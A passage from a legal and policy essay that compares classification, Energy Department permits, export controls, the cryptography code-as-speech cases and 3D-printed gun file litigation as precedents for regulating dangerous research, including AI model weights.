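The Navy has much less power over research that Coldwater does outside the contract. Under ordinary classification rules, a discovery from that research can become secret only if it incorporates classified information the company was given, and if the government at least partly owns or controls the discovery or had it produced. If Coldwater had found the same pattern in its whale recordings before it heard the Navy's, it could have published the finding. Afterwards, it would be harder to show that the finding didn't draw on the Navy's recordings, since the engineers can't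 forget what they have heard. If the company thinks a private discovery may be secret, it must protect the discovery and ask the interested agency to decide.

### The Energy Department's permits

A company can seek access to nuclear secrets for its own research without having a government customer. Under eCFR's *Applications*, anyone may apply to the Department of Energy for a permit to see Restricted Data, much as the AEC once offered permits to the centrifuge companies. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1016.1 Purpose* limits permit holders to Secret and Confidential information, the two lower levels of classification. eCFR's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* sets out the department's own process for approving their facilities.

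In return, the company accepts limits on what it can do with its own discoveries. eCFR's *Review, classification and marking of classified information* requires a permit holder to classify the Restricted Data it generates as well as the data it receives. Anyone with access must also submit for review any material that might contain Restricted Data, even if it came from published sources.

Of the American arrangements described so far, this one comes closest to fitting a company that funds its own dangerous research. But the department can classify a company's private results because Congress gave nuclear information a special status in the Atomic Energy Act. Model weights have no such status, so a permit system for them would need its own law.

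### How well companies protect the secrets

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Its inspectors can arrive unannounced, and each company must inspect itself every year. If a secret goes missing, the company must investigate immediately and report the loss promptly. When the investigation is finished, it must name the people mainly responsible. The company must also tell the FBI about possible espionage.

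DCSA can suspend a company's clearance. The company then can't win new classified contracts, but it can finish existing ones if the customer agrees. If DCSA revokes the clearance, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. This is a severe penalty for a company that depends on defence work.

Defense Department guidance generally calls for inspecting each facility every 12 or 18 months. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) completed 4,634 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, and at that rate a facility would wait between two and three years on average. Officials told GAO that they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year an inspection was late. DCSA proposed hiring hundreds more field staff in 2023, but two years later the Pentagon had not adopted any version of the plan. Pentagon officials said this was because the plan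 lacked supporting data.

DCSA recorded 815 security violations in the 2025 fiscal year, and most of them were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Companies had resolved about 70% of the violations by September. These figures don't measure how many secrets reached a foreign government. They also depend heavily on self-reporting, so a company that monitors its computers closely may look worse than one that misses its own spills.

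In the best-known failure, Edward Snowden, an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a large collection of secret National Security Agency documents in 2013. The leak happened because someone the government had investigated and cleared decided to break the rules. His employer's safes and alarms were not at fault, since he worked at a government site. Background checks can reduce that risk but can't eliminate it, and one person with broad access can do enormous damage.

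The program still separates research from its spread more completely than any of the earlier precedents. The government has also found it fairly easy to maintain that separation under pressure, because it ordered the work and usually wants it to continue. The H5N1 experiments had no comparable customer. The program has little reach abroad. A Norwegian company that found the submarine pattern on its own, for example, could publish it without asking the US Navy.

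### A company that sells its secrets to the public

AI developers already work with classified information. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for American national-security agencies, which were already using them in classified settings. The following month, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide models for the department's classified network and said its cleared engineers and safety researchers would be involved.

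These arrangements protect the government's secrets from the company's uncleared staff and from outsiders, but they don't make the developer's commercial weights secret. An agency could classify Coldwater's private research only if it met two conditions, and a model trained with private money and without classified information would meet neither. If the developer trained a copy of that model on the Navy's recordings, the original would remain unclassified, but the copy would probably be classified because its weights could contain the secrets in a new form.

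The program assumes that the government is a customer. An agency sponsors a company because it needs the company to see something secret, and the agency supplies the secret and a guide to protecting it. A developer that sells to the public has produced the dangerous item itself. An agency could sponsor the developer for some other contract, but the resulting clearance would not govern how the developer stored its other models.

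It also assumes *a limited set of secrets*. In one respect, weights fit this assumption better than most research does, because a rule could identify them as a particular file. The Navy has to list individual facts and hope that engineers recognise them. Coldwater's engineers will also remember the submarine pattern when they change jobs, whereas no one could memorise a model's trillions of numbers.

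The methods for training a model are harder to confine, because researchers carry them between companies. The Navy's recordings stay in a vault except when cleared people need them, but a developer that sells access to its model has to run the weights around the clock, often on many computers in several data centres, to answer questions from customers it has never vetted. The rules could treat the weights as secret and the answers as public, but somebody would then have to check that customers couldn't extract too much of the model's dangerous knowledge by asking questions.

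Finally, the program assumes that *companies accept control in return for contracts*. Coldwater can refuse the Navy's terms and go on selling whale software. A developer that earns most of its money from the public can also refuse, and losing its clearance would hurt it much less than it would hurt a weapons manufacturer. The government could require better protection for commercial weights as a condition of its contracts, but a developer willing to lose those contracts would escape the requirement. To bind every developer, Congress would have to pass a law, or officials would have to use powers created for another purpose, such as export controls.

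The last of the three mismatches seems the most serious. Officials could write a new guide for weights and adapt the rules on premises to data centres, but they cannot get a company's consent by redrafting the manual.

### Guarding weights as if they were classified

A developer could still adopt similar protection voluntarily. In 2024 Sella Nevo and other researchers at RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. They recommended that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access and watch for insider threats, much as cleared companies do with secret documents.

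A single security failure may do more harm when it exposes model weights than when it exposes a written report. A stolen report usually contains only part of a program, and the thief still has to build something from it, whereas a complete set of weights is nearly ready to use. But weight files are so large that a company that limits how fast data can leave its systems has a reasonable chance of noticing when someone copies one.

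Companies cleared for secret work have developed complicated systems for decades by dividing the work so that most engineers see only the part they need. Their experience suggests that Meta is too pessimistic, as a general rule, when it warns that the security needed for its most dangerous category of model may be incompatible with active development. It is less clear whether AI research can be divided in the same way. Many researchers need to run experiments on the whole model, but fewer need to be able to copy it.

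### Objections to a clearance system for AI

Secret work is expensive, particularly for small companies and universities, because it requires secure rooms, separate computers and background checks. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) describes a pilot programme that lets them do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems instead of building their own cleared facilities. This could help a university study a protected model. It would help less if a developer had to secure whole data centres, but the largest developers could probably afford that, and delays might hurt them more than the expense.

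*It would exclude foreign researchers.* The clearance rules require American citizenship. Naturalized citizens can qualify, but many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. An American export measure of June 2026 already raised this problem by covering Anthropic's foreign staff. If a clearance system kept noncitizens away from advanced models, American companies could lose some of their best researchers to competitors abroad.

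A narrower rule could vet only people who can copy the weights, whatever their nationality, and let everyone else work through a controlled connection. This would be better than a ban based on citizenship, though it would still slow researchers who study the weights directly.

*It would protect large companies from competition.* A newcomer to classified work has to find a sponsor, and the cleared contractor best placed to sponsor it may be a rival. If training a powerful model required a clearance on the same terms, the government and existing developers would decide which new companies could compete. The Energy Department's permits avoid that problem because anyone can apply, but companies that already have security staff and lawyers still have an advantage.

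*It would hide dangers from the public.* Outsiders can't inspect Coldwater's work, and its engineers can't publish their doubts without the Navy's approval. The engineers can report security problems to government hotlines, and auditors such as GAO publish findings about the program as a whole, but neither would let independent scientists check whether an AI model was safe.

A supporter could reply that a developer can keep its weights secret and still publish its safety test results and accident reports, and let outsiders examine the model through hosted access. This is a good answer only if the law guarantees that disclosure and access. Under the existing program, the customer can withhold even unclassified results, and a developer with an embarrassing safety test would have an obvious reason to want the same power.

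## Export controls: free to work at home, licensed to transfer

Export controls apply even to companies that have never signed a government contract. An American company can usually develop sensitive technology on its own premises without permission, but it may need a licence to send the results abroad or show them to a foreign employee. It may not need a licence to make the results public.

### What counts as an export

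The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Weapons and other military items fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers nearly everything in the United States and everything of American origin anywhere in the world. That includes software and *technology*, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The rules also generally cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is bound for one of the most heavily sanctioned countries. For certain sensitive items there is no minimum. Some goods with no American parts are also covered if the manufacturer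 used particular American technology or equipment to make them.

An item can fall under the rules without needing a licence. To find out whether it needs one, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List and checks the destination, recipient and intended use. If she is unsure, she can ask BIS to classify the item or give an advisory opinion. BIS can also send a company an *is-informed letter*, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for stated exports, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

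The rules apply to several kinds of transfer:

- An **export** is sending or taking an item out of the United States, whether by ship or by email.
- A **re-export** is sending it from one foreign country to another. An Indian company that bought American technology might need American permission to pass it on to a Russian one.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of user or use within one foreign country.
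- A **deemed export** is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The law treats a deemed export as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A company "releases" technology to her when she learns it by inspecting something, reading about it or talking to a colleague. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not a release. But a company that knowingly gives her the password to a controlled file needs the same permission it would need to give her the file.

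To get a licence for a foreign employee, the company sends BIS her passport, visa and work authorisation. According to Mondaq's *New Guidance For Foreign Employee Export License Applications*, the company must also describe the technology, explain why her job requires it, and supply a résumé covering her education, previous jobs and any military service. It needs a technology control plan that sets out how it will keep her away from everything the licence doesn't cover.

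### What the rules leave out

One of the two exclusions that matter most to researchers is the *published exclusion*, which removes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once somebody has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists public libraries, open conferences and public websites among its examples. A subscription journal also qualifies, provided that anyone may subscribe.

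The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers in any country, if its author intends it to become public once a journal accepts it. Some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making guns remain controlled even after publication.

The *fundamental research exclusion* in section 734.8 covers technology or software that comes out of fundamental research, during or at the end of the work, even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that the work still qualifies if every journal rejects it.

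A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without ending the fundamental research exclusion. The exclusion ends if the sponsor has the right to approve publication or, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, if a rule restricts which nationalities may join the team. It covers only the information that the research produces, not laboratory equipment or controlled technology that the scientists obtained from others to do the work.

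A research result becomes subject to export controls if the researchers decide to keep it confidential, and stops being subject to them if they later drop every restriction. This is how the plan to share the H5N1 papers selectively brought them under export law. Under a note now in section 734.8, research under voluntary government review counts as intended for publication when the scientists release it in line with that review. It is unclear whether this would have helped Fouchier and Kawaoka, who needed to discuss their results during the review.

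The definition of fundamental research closely follows NSDD-189, the 1985 presidential directive that made selective release of the H5N1 papers harder. President Reagan signed it when the government feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for military use. But a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson had concluded in 1982 that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss of technology. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), therefore made classification the way to control information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. An agency has to consider classifying the work before it awards the grant. If the agency doesn't classify it, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of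 the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The directive thus protects both doing research and sharing it, but only if the work is federally funded. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive contained a loophole. The closing exception does leave room for one, because export controls rest on statutes. Section 734.8 currently keeps those controls from applying to university research, but BIS could narrow that section by issuing a new rule.

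### One file handled in four ways

Suppose Coldwater Acoustics, the invented company that sells whale-recognition software, uses its own money to develop a more sensitive underwater microphone and describes the manufacturing process in a single file. The file is unclassified and has nothing to do with the Navy, but the process is on the Commerce Control List, so Coldwater would need a licence to send the file to China, though not to Canada.

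| What Coldwater does with the file | Does it need a licence? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it among employees who are citizens or permanent residents | No, because this is not an export | A foreign colleague reads it |
| Shows it to a Chinese engineer in the next room | Yes, because this is a deemed export to China | She is a permanent resident, or is co-writing a paper on the process that Coldwater intends to publish |
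| Emails it to a factory in Shanghai | Yes, because this is an export | The recipient is a journal editor considering it for publication |
| Posts it on a public website | No, because the file is now published | A separate rule covers the file, such as the one on encryption software |

Export law barely restricts the work as long as the file stays among Americans. BIS does restrict what Americans may do anywhere to help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, but those restrictions don't cover a better microphone.

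Whether Coldwater needs a licence to show the page to an engineer in the next room depends on who the engineer is. A Canadian could see it without one. If the file were a program, Coldwater could give the Chinese engineer the *object code*, the version that a computer runs, without a licence, because for software only releasing source code counts as a deemed export.

Emailing the file to the factory is the simplest kind of export. But a Coldwater employee who goes to Norway and sends the file to herself with strong end-to-end encryption has not exported it, provided nobody else has the key and she doesn't deliberately store the file in a country such as China.

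Posting the file frees it from these regulations but not from other laws. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), since replaced, considered the case of a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Presenting her paper without clearance would not fall under the export regulations, but she could still face penalties for breaking the terms of her grant. Similarly, Coldwater could not post anything it had learned from the Navy's secret recordings.

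Intent affects these answers because both exclusions can depend on whether the author means to publish. Coldwater may email the process to a professor in Shanghai who is reviewing it for a journal, but may not sell it to the same professor. Intent also affects the punishment, since a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Civil liability is strict, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out, so an honest mistake can still lead to a fine.

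Coldwater could therefore lawfully email the file to the factory without a licence if it had posted the file online an hour earlier. Just Security defends the exclusion by arguing that controlling widely available information would be futile and would hold back research and public debate. That argument is convincing for information that is already public, but it doesn't explain why Coldwater should be free to publish the process for the first time, when control would still have been possible. Freedom of speech explains this better. Harvard Law Review connects the exclusion with First Amendment values, and a licence to publish would be a prior restraint of the kind that the government struggled to defend in its case against *The Progressive*.

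In practice, a company's self-interest closes much of this gap. Coldwater would be foolish to post a valuable process where every competitor could copy it. An organisation that benefits from giving its work away doesn't have this reason to keep it private.

### The professor and his research assistants

Deemed-export rules let the government influence who takes part in research inside the United States. The best-known example is the prosecution of J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. The case arose under the Arms Export Control Act and ITAR, not the dual-use regulations, but both systems treat disclosure to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

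In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth held a minority stake, to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to alter the flow of air over a wing. Roth worked on the project with two graduate students: Truman Bonds, who was American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. According to the appeals court's decision, *United States v. Roth* (6th Cir. 2011), the team first tried to divide the work so that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it.

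The division lasted only a few months. According to *Government's Trial Brief*, the prosecution's account by Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, Bonds began emailing his weekly reports to Dai in about July 2005, with Roth's consent. Dai also used a device built to measure the force of the actuators, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, was shown how it worked. In May 2006 Roth asked the university to let Nourgostar replace Dai, who was about to graduate. The university's export control officer reviewed the project, concluded that the data was controlled, and warned Roth not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. Roth took a paper report, a flash drive and a laptop containing project files, and while there had Dai email him a draft paper through a Chinese professor's account.

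A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 on one count of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal export and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, as Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011) reports.

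Roth had told the university that the subject of the research was in the public domain. His claim had some basis, since he had published on plasma technology himself, but new measurements on a published subject aren't automatically public. On appeal he argued that the data was not yet military because the team planned to test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first. The judges ruled that the controls applied to every stage of a project whose final goal was a military drone. They also ruled that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the data was on the official list of military items.

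The Daily Beast's *He Said He Was Just a Plasma Scientist* reports that Roth still maintained after his release that the dispute was about academic freedom. He had a point about his laboratory, since a professor who can't assign foreign students to a project may struggle to staff it. But the contract barred foreign nationals, and Roth had signed a document acknowledging the export controls. He could have continued the work with Bonds or chosen a project without those restrictions. The case therefore shows that the government can control who joins restricted research at home, but not that a scientist doing open research risks prison for working with foreign students.

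### The European exemption for basic research

The European Union exempts *basic scientific research* from its controls on technology, along with information in the public domain and the minimum information needed for a patent application. It defines such research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. The current regulation, adopted in 2021, kept these exemptions from the earlier regulation, which the Dutch government applied to Fouchier's paper.

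The European exemption depends on the purpose of the research, whereas the American one depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish it. Engineers at a university who openly develop a better sonar would probably qualify in the United States, where NSDD-189 covers "basic and applied research", but might not in Europe. A company that studies the physics of sound and keeps its results secret would fail the American test but could pass the European one. The EU also has no equivalent of the American clause on manuscripts, which is why the Dutch could demand a licence before Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*.

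The American test is easier to apply because researchers know which restrictions they have accepted, whereas they can describe almost any project as practical when applying for a grant and as fundamental when in court. Its weakness is that it leaves dangerous applied work uncontrolled simply because the researchers want to publish it.

EU rules are less strict about sharing technology with foreigners who are already inside the EU. A laboratory in Rotterdam can generally show a controlled file to a Chinese colleague there without an export licence, because the technology hasn't left the EU. The 2021 regulation does cover some technical assistance to visitors from outside the EU when it could contribute to weapons.

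### Why the line has lasted

The separation between work and transfer has lasted longer in export control than in virology. NSDD-189 dates from the Cold War, when the government had good reason to think that Soviet engineers were reading American papers, and the exclusion that shares its definition of fundamental research is still in force. When BIS worried about encryption software and gun files, it made narrow exceptions for them and kept the general rule. The line is also fairly easy to understand, because a company knows when it is sending a file abroad. In virology, a researcher may not know in advance whether her experiment will produce something dangerous.

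A sceptic could answer that the line between domestic work and transfer has lasted because export law restricts domestic work so little. When officials fear the research itself, they use other powers, such as classifying it or refusing to fund it. The exclusion for published information also lets export officials avoid the kind of dispute over publication that caused most of the trouble with H5N1 and *The Progressive*.

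The sceptic is mostly right. Forty years of export control show that a government can restrict private transfers of things their owners would rather not give away, but they provide little evidence about whether it could restrict publication. The regime does constrain work at home, though, because deemed-export rules restrict hiring and teamwork even in companies that have no government contract. These rules are also the main exception to the regime's otherwise clear separation of doing research from spreading it, since restricting who may see the work partly determines whether a laboratory staffed largely by foreigners can do it.

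The distinction between work and transfer has changed less than the rules on who may receive a transfer. In September 2025 BIS extended certain restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on its lists. It then suspended the change for a year, and in November 2026 it lengthened the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce with China, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

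Export controls reach people outside the jurisdiction better than any of the earlier precedents. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the owner of a foreign data centre may need American permission to start providing Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from certain chips it already has (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Foreign companies have a reason to comply because they could otherwise lose access to American technology. The controls don't reach a foreign scientist who makes the same discovery without American technology. BIS officials investigating abroad are also supposed to respect local law as far as possible.

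Nobody knows how much controlled technology has stayed restricted, because successful smuggling and spying go unreported. The Corson panel found that a significant amount had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, despite the controls of the time. Export controls normally stop applying to material once its author lawfully publishes it.

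## When publishing code or design files counts as transfer

The exclusion for published material makes sense if publication only spreads knowledge. But someone who downloads an encryption program can use it to hide her messages, and someone who downloads a gun design can print the gun, without learning how either works. American officials have therefore tried to control such files as if they were goods, and the people who wrote the files have answered that they are speech. The same dispute now affects model weights.

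### Secrecy orders for cryptographers

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the science of secret codes. Then academics began to publish methods strong enough to worry the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA had no general power to censor their work, but it could use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 against anyone who applied for a patent.

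When an application looks sensitive, the Patent Office shows it to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. She gets no patent until the agency relents, and if she disobeys she can go to prison for up to two years. She may keep developing the invention, though, and the Act would not have stopped her from publishing it if she had never applied for a patent. The House Committee on Government Operations complained in 1980 that private inventors had to choose between giving up ownership of their ideas and risking confiscation.

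About 3,400 secrecy orders were in force in mid-1951 and 6,100 at the end of 1958, and the number then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate or tested the Act against the First Amendment. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten.

In 1950, a Navy patent lawyer explained the need for secrecy using the example of a paint that kept ships' hulls clean. He said he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, whereas the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". The description was therefore more dangerous than the paint itself, but an AI model's weights are more dangerous than a technical report about them.

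In April 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders for a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. The inventors complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders before the end of the year.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to a professional society for engineers, warning that discussing cryptography at international meetings might break the rules on exporting arms. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. At a conference that autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two papers on behalf of his graduate students, because the university's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend.

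The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked researchers to cooperate. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication but remain free to ignore its objections. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Some authors submitted papers during the 1980s, and the agency asked for few changes.

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers resembled Gregory Breit's wartime committee on fission papers, but fewer cryptographers shared the government's fears. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but someone who had received the paper for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review avoided a constitutional fight, but a single reader who disagreed with the NSA could still make a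 paper public.

### The book and the disk

By the 1990s the dispute had shifted from papers to software. The State Department listed encryption software as a munition, so Americans needed a licence to send it abroad or to post it where foreigners could download it. Three men challenged this in court.

In 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said he could export the book freely. When he then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, it said he needed a licence. Officials argued that the disk spared a foreign user the work of typing in the code and correcting any mistakes.

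In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's lawsuit. He assumed that the code was speech but held that the government was controlling the disk for what it could do, not for the ideas on it. The rule therefore had to pass only *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important government interest and a restriction that burdens speech no more than necessary. A rule that targets speech for its content normally faces *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it. In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the free-speech question, because responsibility for encryption had moved to the Commerce Department.

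Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and at first said the same about his paper describing it. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The next year she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's licensing system.

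In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. She also objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and didn't have to defend a refusal in court. She left open whether object code, which people don't normally read, was speech.

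That September the full court withdrew her opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. The case went back to Patel's court and ended in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research. The EFF, a digital-rights group that supported his lawsuit, argues that its challenges in the 1990s helped establish the principle that "code is speech". That is a fair account of their influence, but the panel's withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent.

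Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing code but needed a licence for the electronic version. He lost in 1998, when a judge held that source code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts should consider the code's function when deciding how much regulation to allow, and indicated that intermediate scrutiny was the right test. It sent the case back without deciding whether the newly loosened export rules were constitutional.

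*Junger* is therefore the strongest appellate precedent of the three, but it protects authors less than the slogan suggests. The government can restrict the export of a program for a good enough reason, even when the program is speech.

### How the controls loosened

The government relaxed the encryption rules in steps. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys (longer keys are harder to guess) if they promised to develop *key recovery*, a way for officials with legal authority to unlock the data. In 1998, the government dropped that condition and let banks and some other businesses abroad buy stronger products. From January 2000, companies could sell most encryption to private customers abroad after one technical review, whatever the key length.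 People could also post publicly available source code if they emailed officials the web address.

Much of the pressure came from business. American software companies were losing customers to foreign competitors, online shopping needed secure payments, and a bill to lift the controls had hundreds of supporters in Congress. The products permitted for export were also becoming obviously weak. In 1998 the EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

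Strong encryption had already spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann's email program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the matter. In 1997 his company got around the export rule by using the exception for books, which Karn had treated as an absurdity. It exported the source code of a new version as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned them.

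The courts' contribution is harder to determine. The White House announced the 2000 changes in September 1999, four months after the *Bernstein* panel ruled. The litigation probably helps explain why source code received special treatment, since Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish it. But the government had begun relaxing the controls before any appeals court ruled against it, and its biggest concessions went to companies selling finished products.

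The encryption controls did well on two of the four tests. They clearly separated conduct from dissemination, since any American could write a cipher at home, and that freedom survived the dispute. Officials responded to pressure by loosening the limits on sharing, whereas in virology they restricted the experiments. The controls did badly on the other two tests, because foreign programmers didn't need American permission and the restricted programs got out.

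### Files that print guns

Fewer businesses have supported the publication of gun files. Federal law generally lets an adult who may own a gun make one at home for personal use without a licence. But in May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, because letting foreigners download them might be an unlicensed export. Someone who could legally print the pistol at home could therefore get into legal trouble for posting its files online.

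Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015 over its files for 3D-printed guns. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish them, but several states objected and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. When the Commerce Department took over regulation of most such files in 2020, it kept control over the online posting of those that are ready to print.

New Jersey restricted both making the guns and sharing the files. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing files for state residents. The company took them offline and mailed customers USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means" to a person in the state who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The same law forbids anyone without that registration or license to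 print a gun.

The company went back online in 2020 with a screening system that turns away people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence and everyone outside the United States. New Jersey had changed the behaviour of a company in Texas. But by then people had already downloaded the company's earlier files millions of times, according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) by its lawyers, Blackman and Flores.

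On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's case against New Jersey because it could not tell whether the First Amendment covered the company's files. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, accepted that some code is speech but excluded "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had grouped together everything from plain-text notes on gun laws to technical model files, and had not identified which of the technical files were ready for a printer. It had refused the trial judge's invitation to add the missing details.

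The Third Circuit didn't decide whether the law would survive if the files were speech. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a group that supports gun control, therefore goes too far when it reads the decision as confirming that states may restrict files designed for unlicensed gun-making. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, depending on how "expressive" judges find it.

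The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and in August the company asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Blackman and Flores argue that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit first asked whether code communicates and considered its function only when weighing the regulation. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, so an author may have to prove that her code is expressive before the First Amendment applies. In September the Supreme Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Such a request suggests some interest but doesn't mean the Court will hear the case.

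People who make guns at home won a separate victory. Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* reports that a judge found that restrictions in a federal rule violated due process and went against the country's tradition of home gunsmithing. The order protects Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, its partner in the New Jersey case, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026). It concerns a federal rule, so it doesn't legalise printing a gun in New Jersey. In 2026 federal courts gave some people who make guns more protection, but have so far refused to protect people who share the files.

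### Are model weights speech?

Nobody knows whether American courts would treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unclear. The argument that they are speech has roughly four premises:

1. Source code is speech because people use it to share ideas, even though computers can also run it.
2. Researchers publish weights for a similar reason, so that others can study and build on their work.
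3. Training a model involves expressive choices about what it learns from and how it answers.
4. People have a right to receive the text a model produces, so restricting the model restricts their access to speech.

*Junger* supports the first premise, though the Third Circuit would require more proof of expression. The second is true of some researchers, who examine weights to find out how a model works. Most people who download a model just want to run it, but the Sixth Circuit protected source code even though most people who downloaded PGP just wanted to encrypt their email.

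The third and fourth premises appear in Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, which defends the outputs of AI models. Barthold compares a developer's choices about training data, objectives and guardrails to the editorial control that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Another article in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models themselves have a claim to be "pure speech" because of how they are made and what they are made of, so a restriction would face strict scrutiny. The article concedes that the point is contestable.

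The editorial comparison works better for rules about a model's opinions than for rules about whether it can break into a power station, since a developer doesn't usually express a view by giving a model that ability. The right to receive information is a better argument because it doesn't depend on the developer expressing a view. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, holds that AI restrictions can raise serious free-speech issues when they affect human readers and listeners. However, a government that restricts only downloads can reply that people can still get the same answers through hosted access. That reply fails for people who can't safely trust a provider with their questions, or who want answers that the provider blocks.

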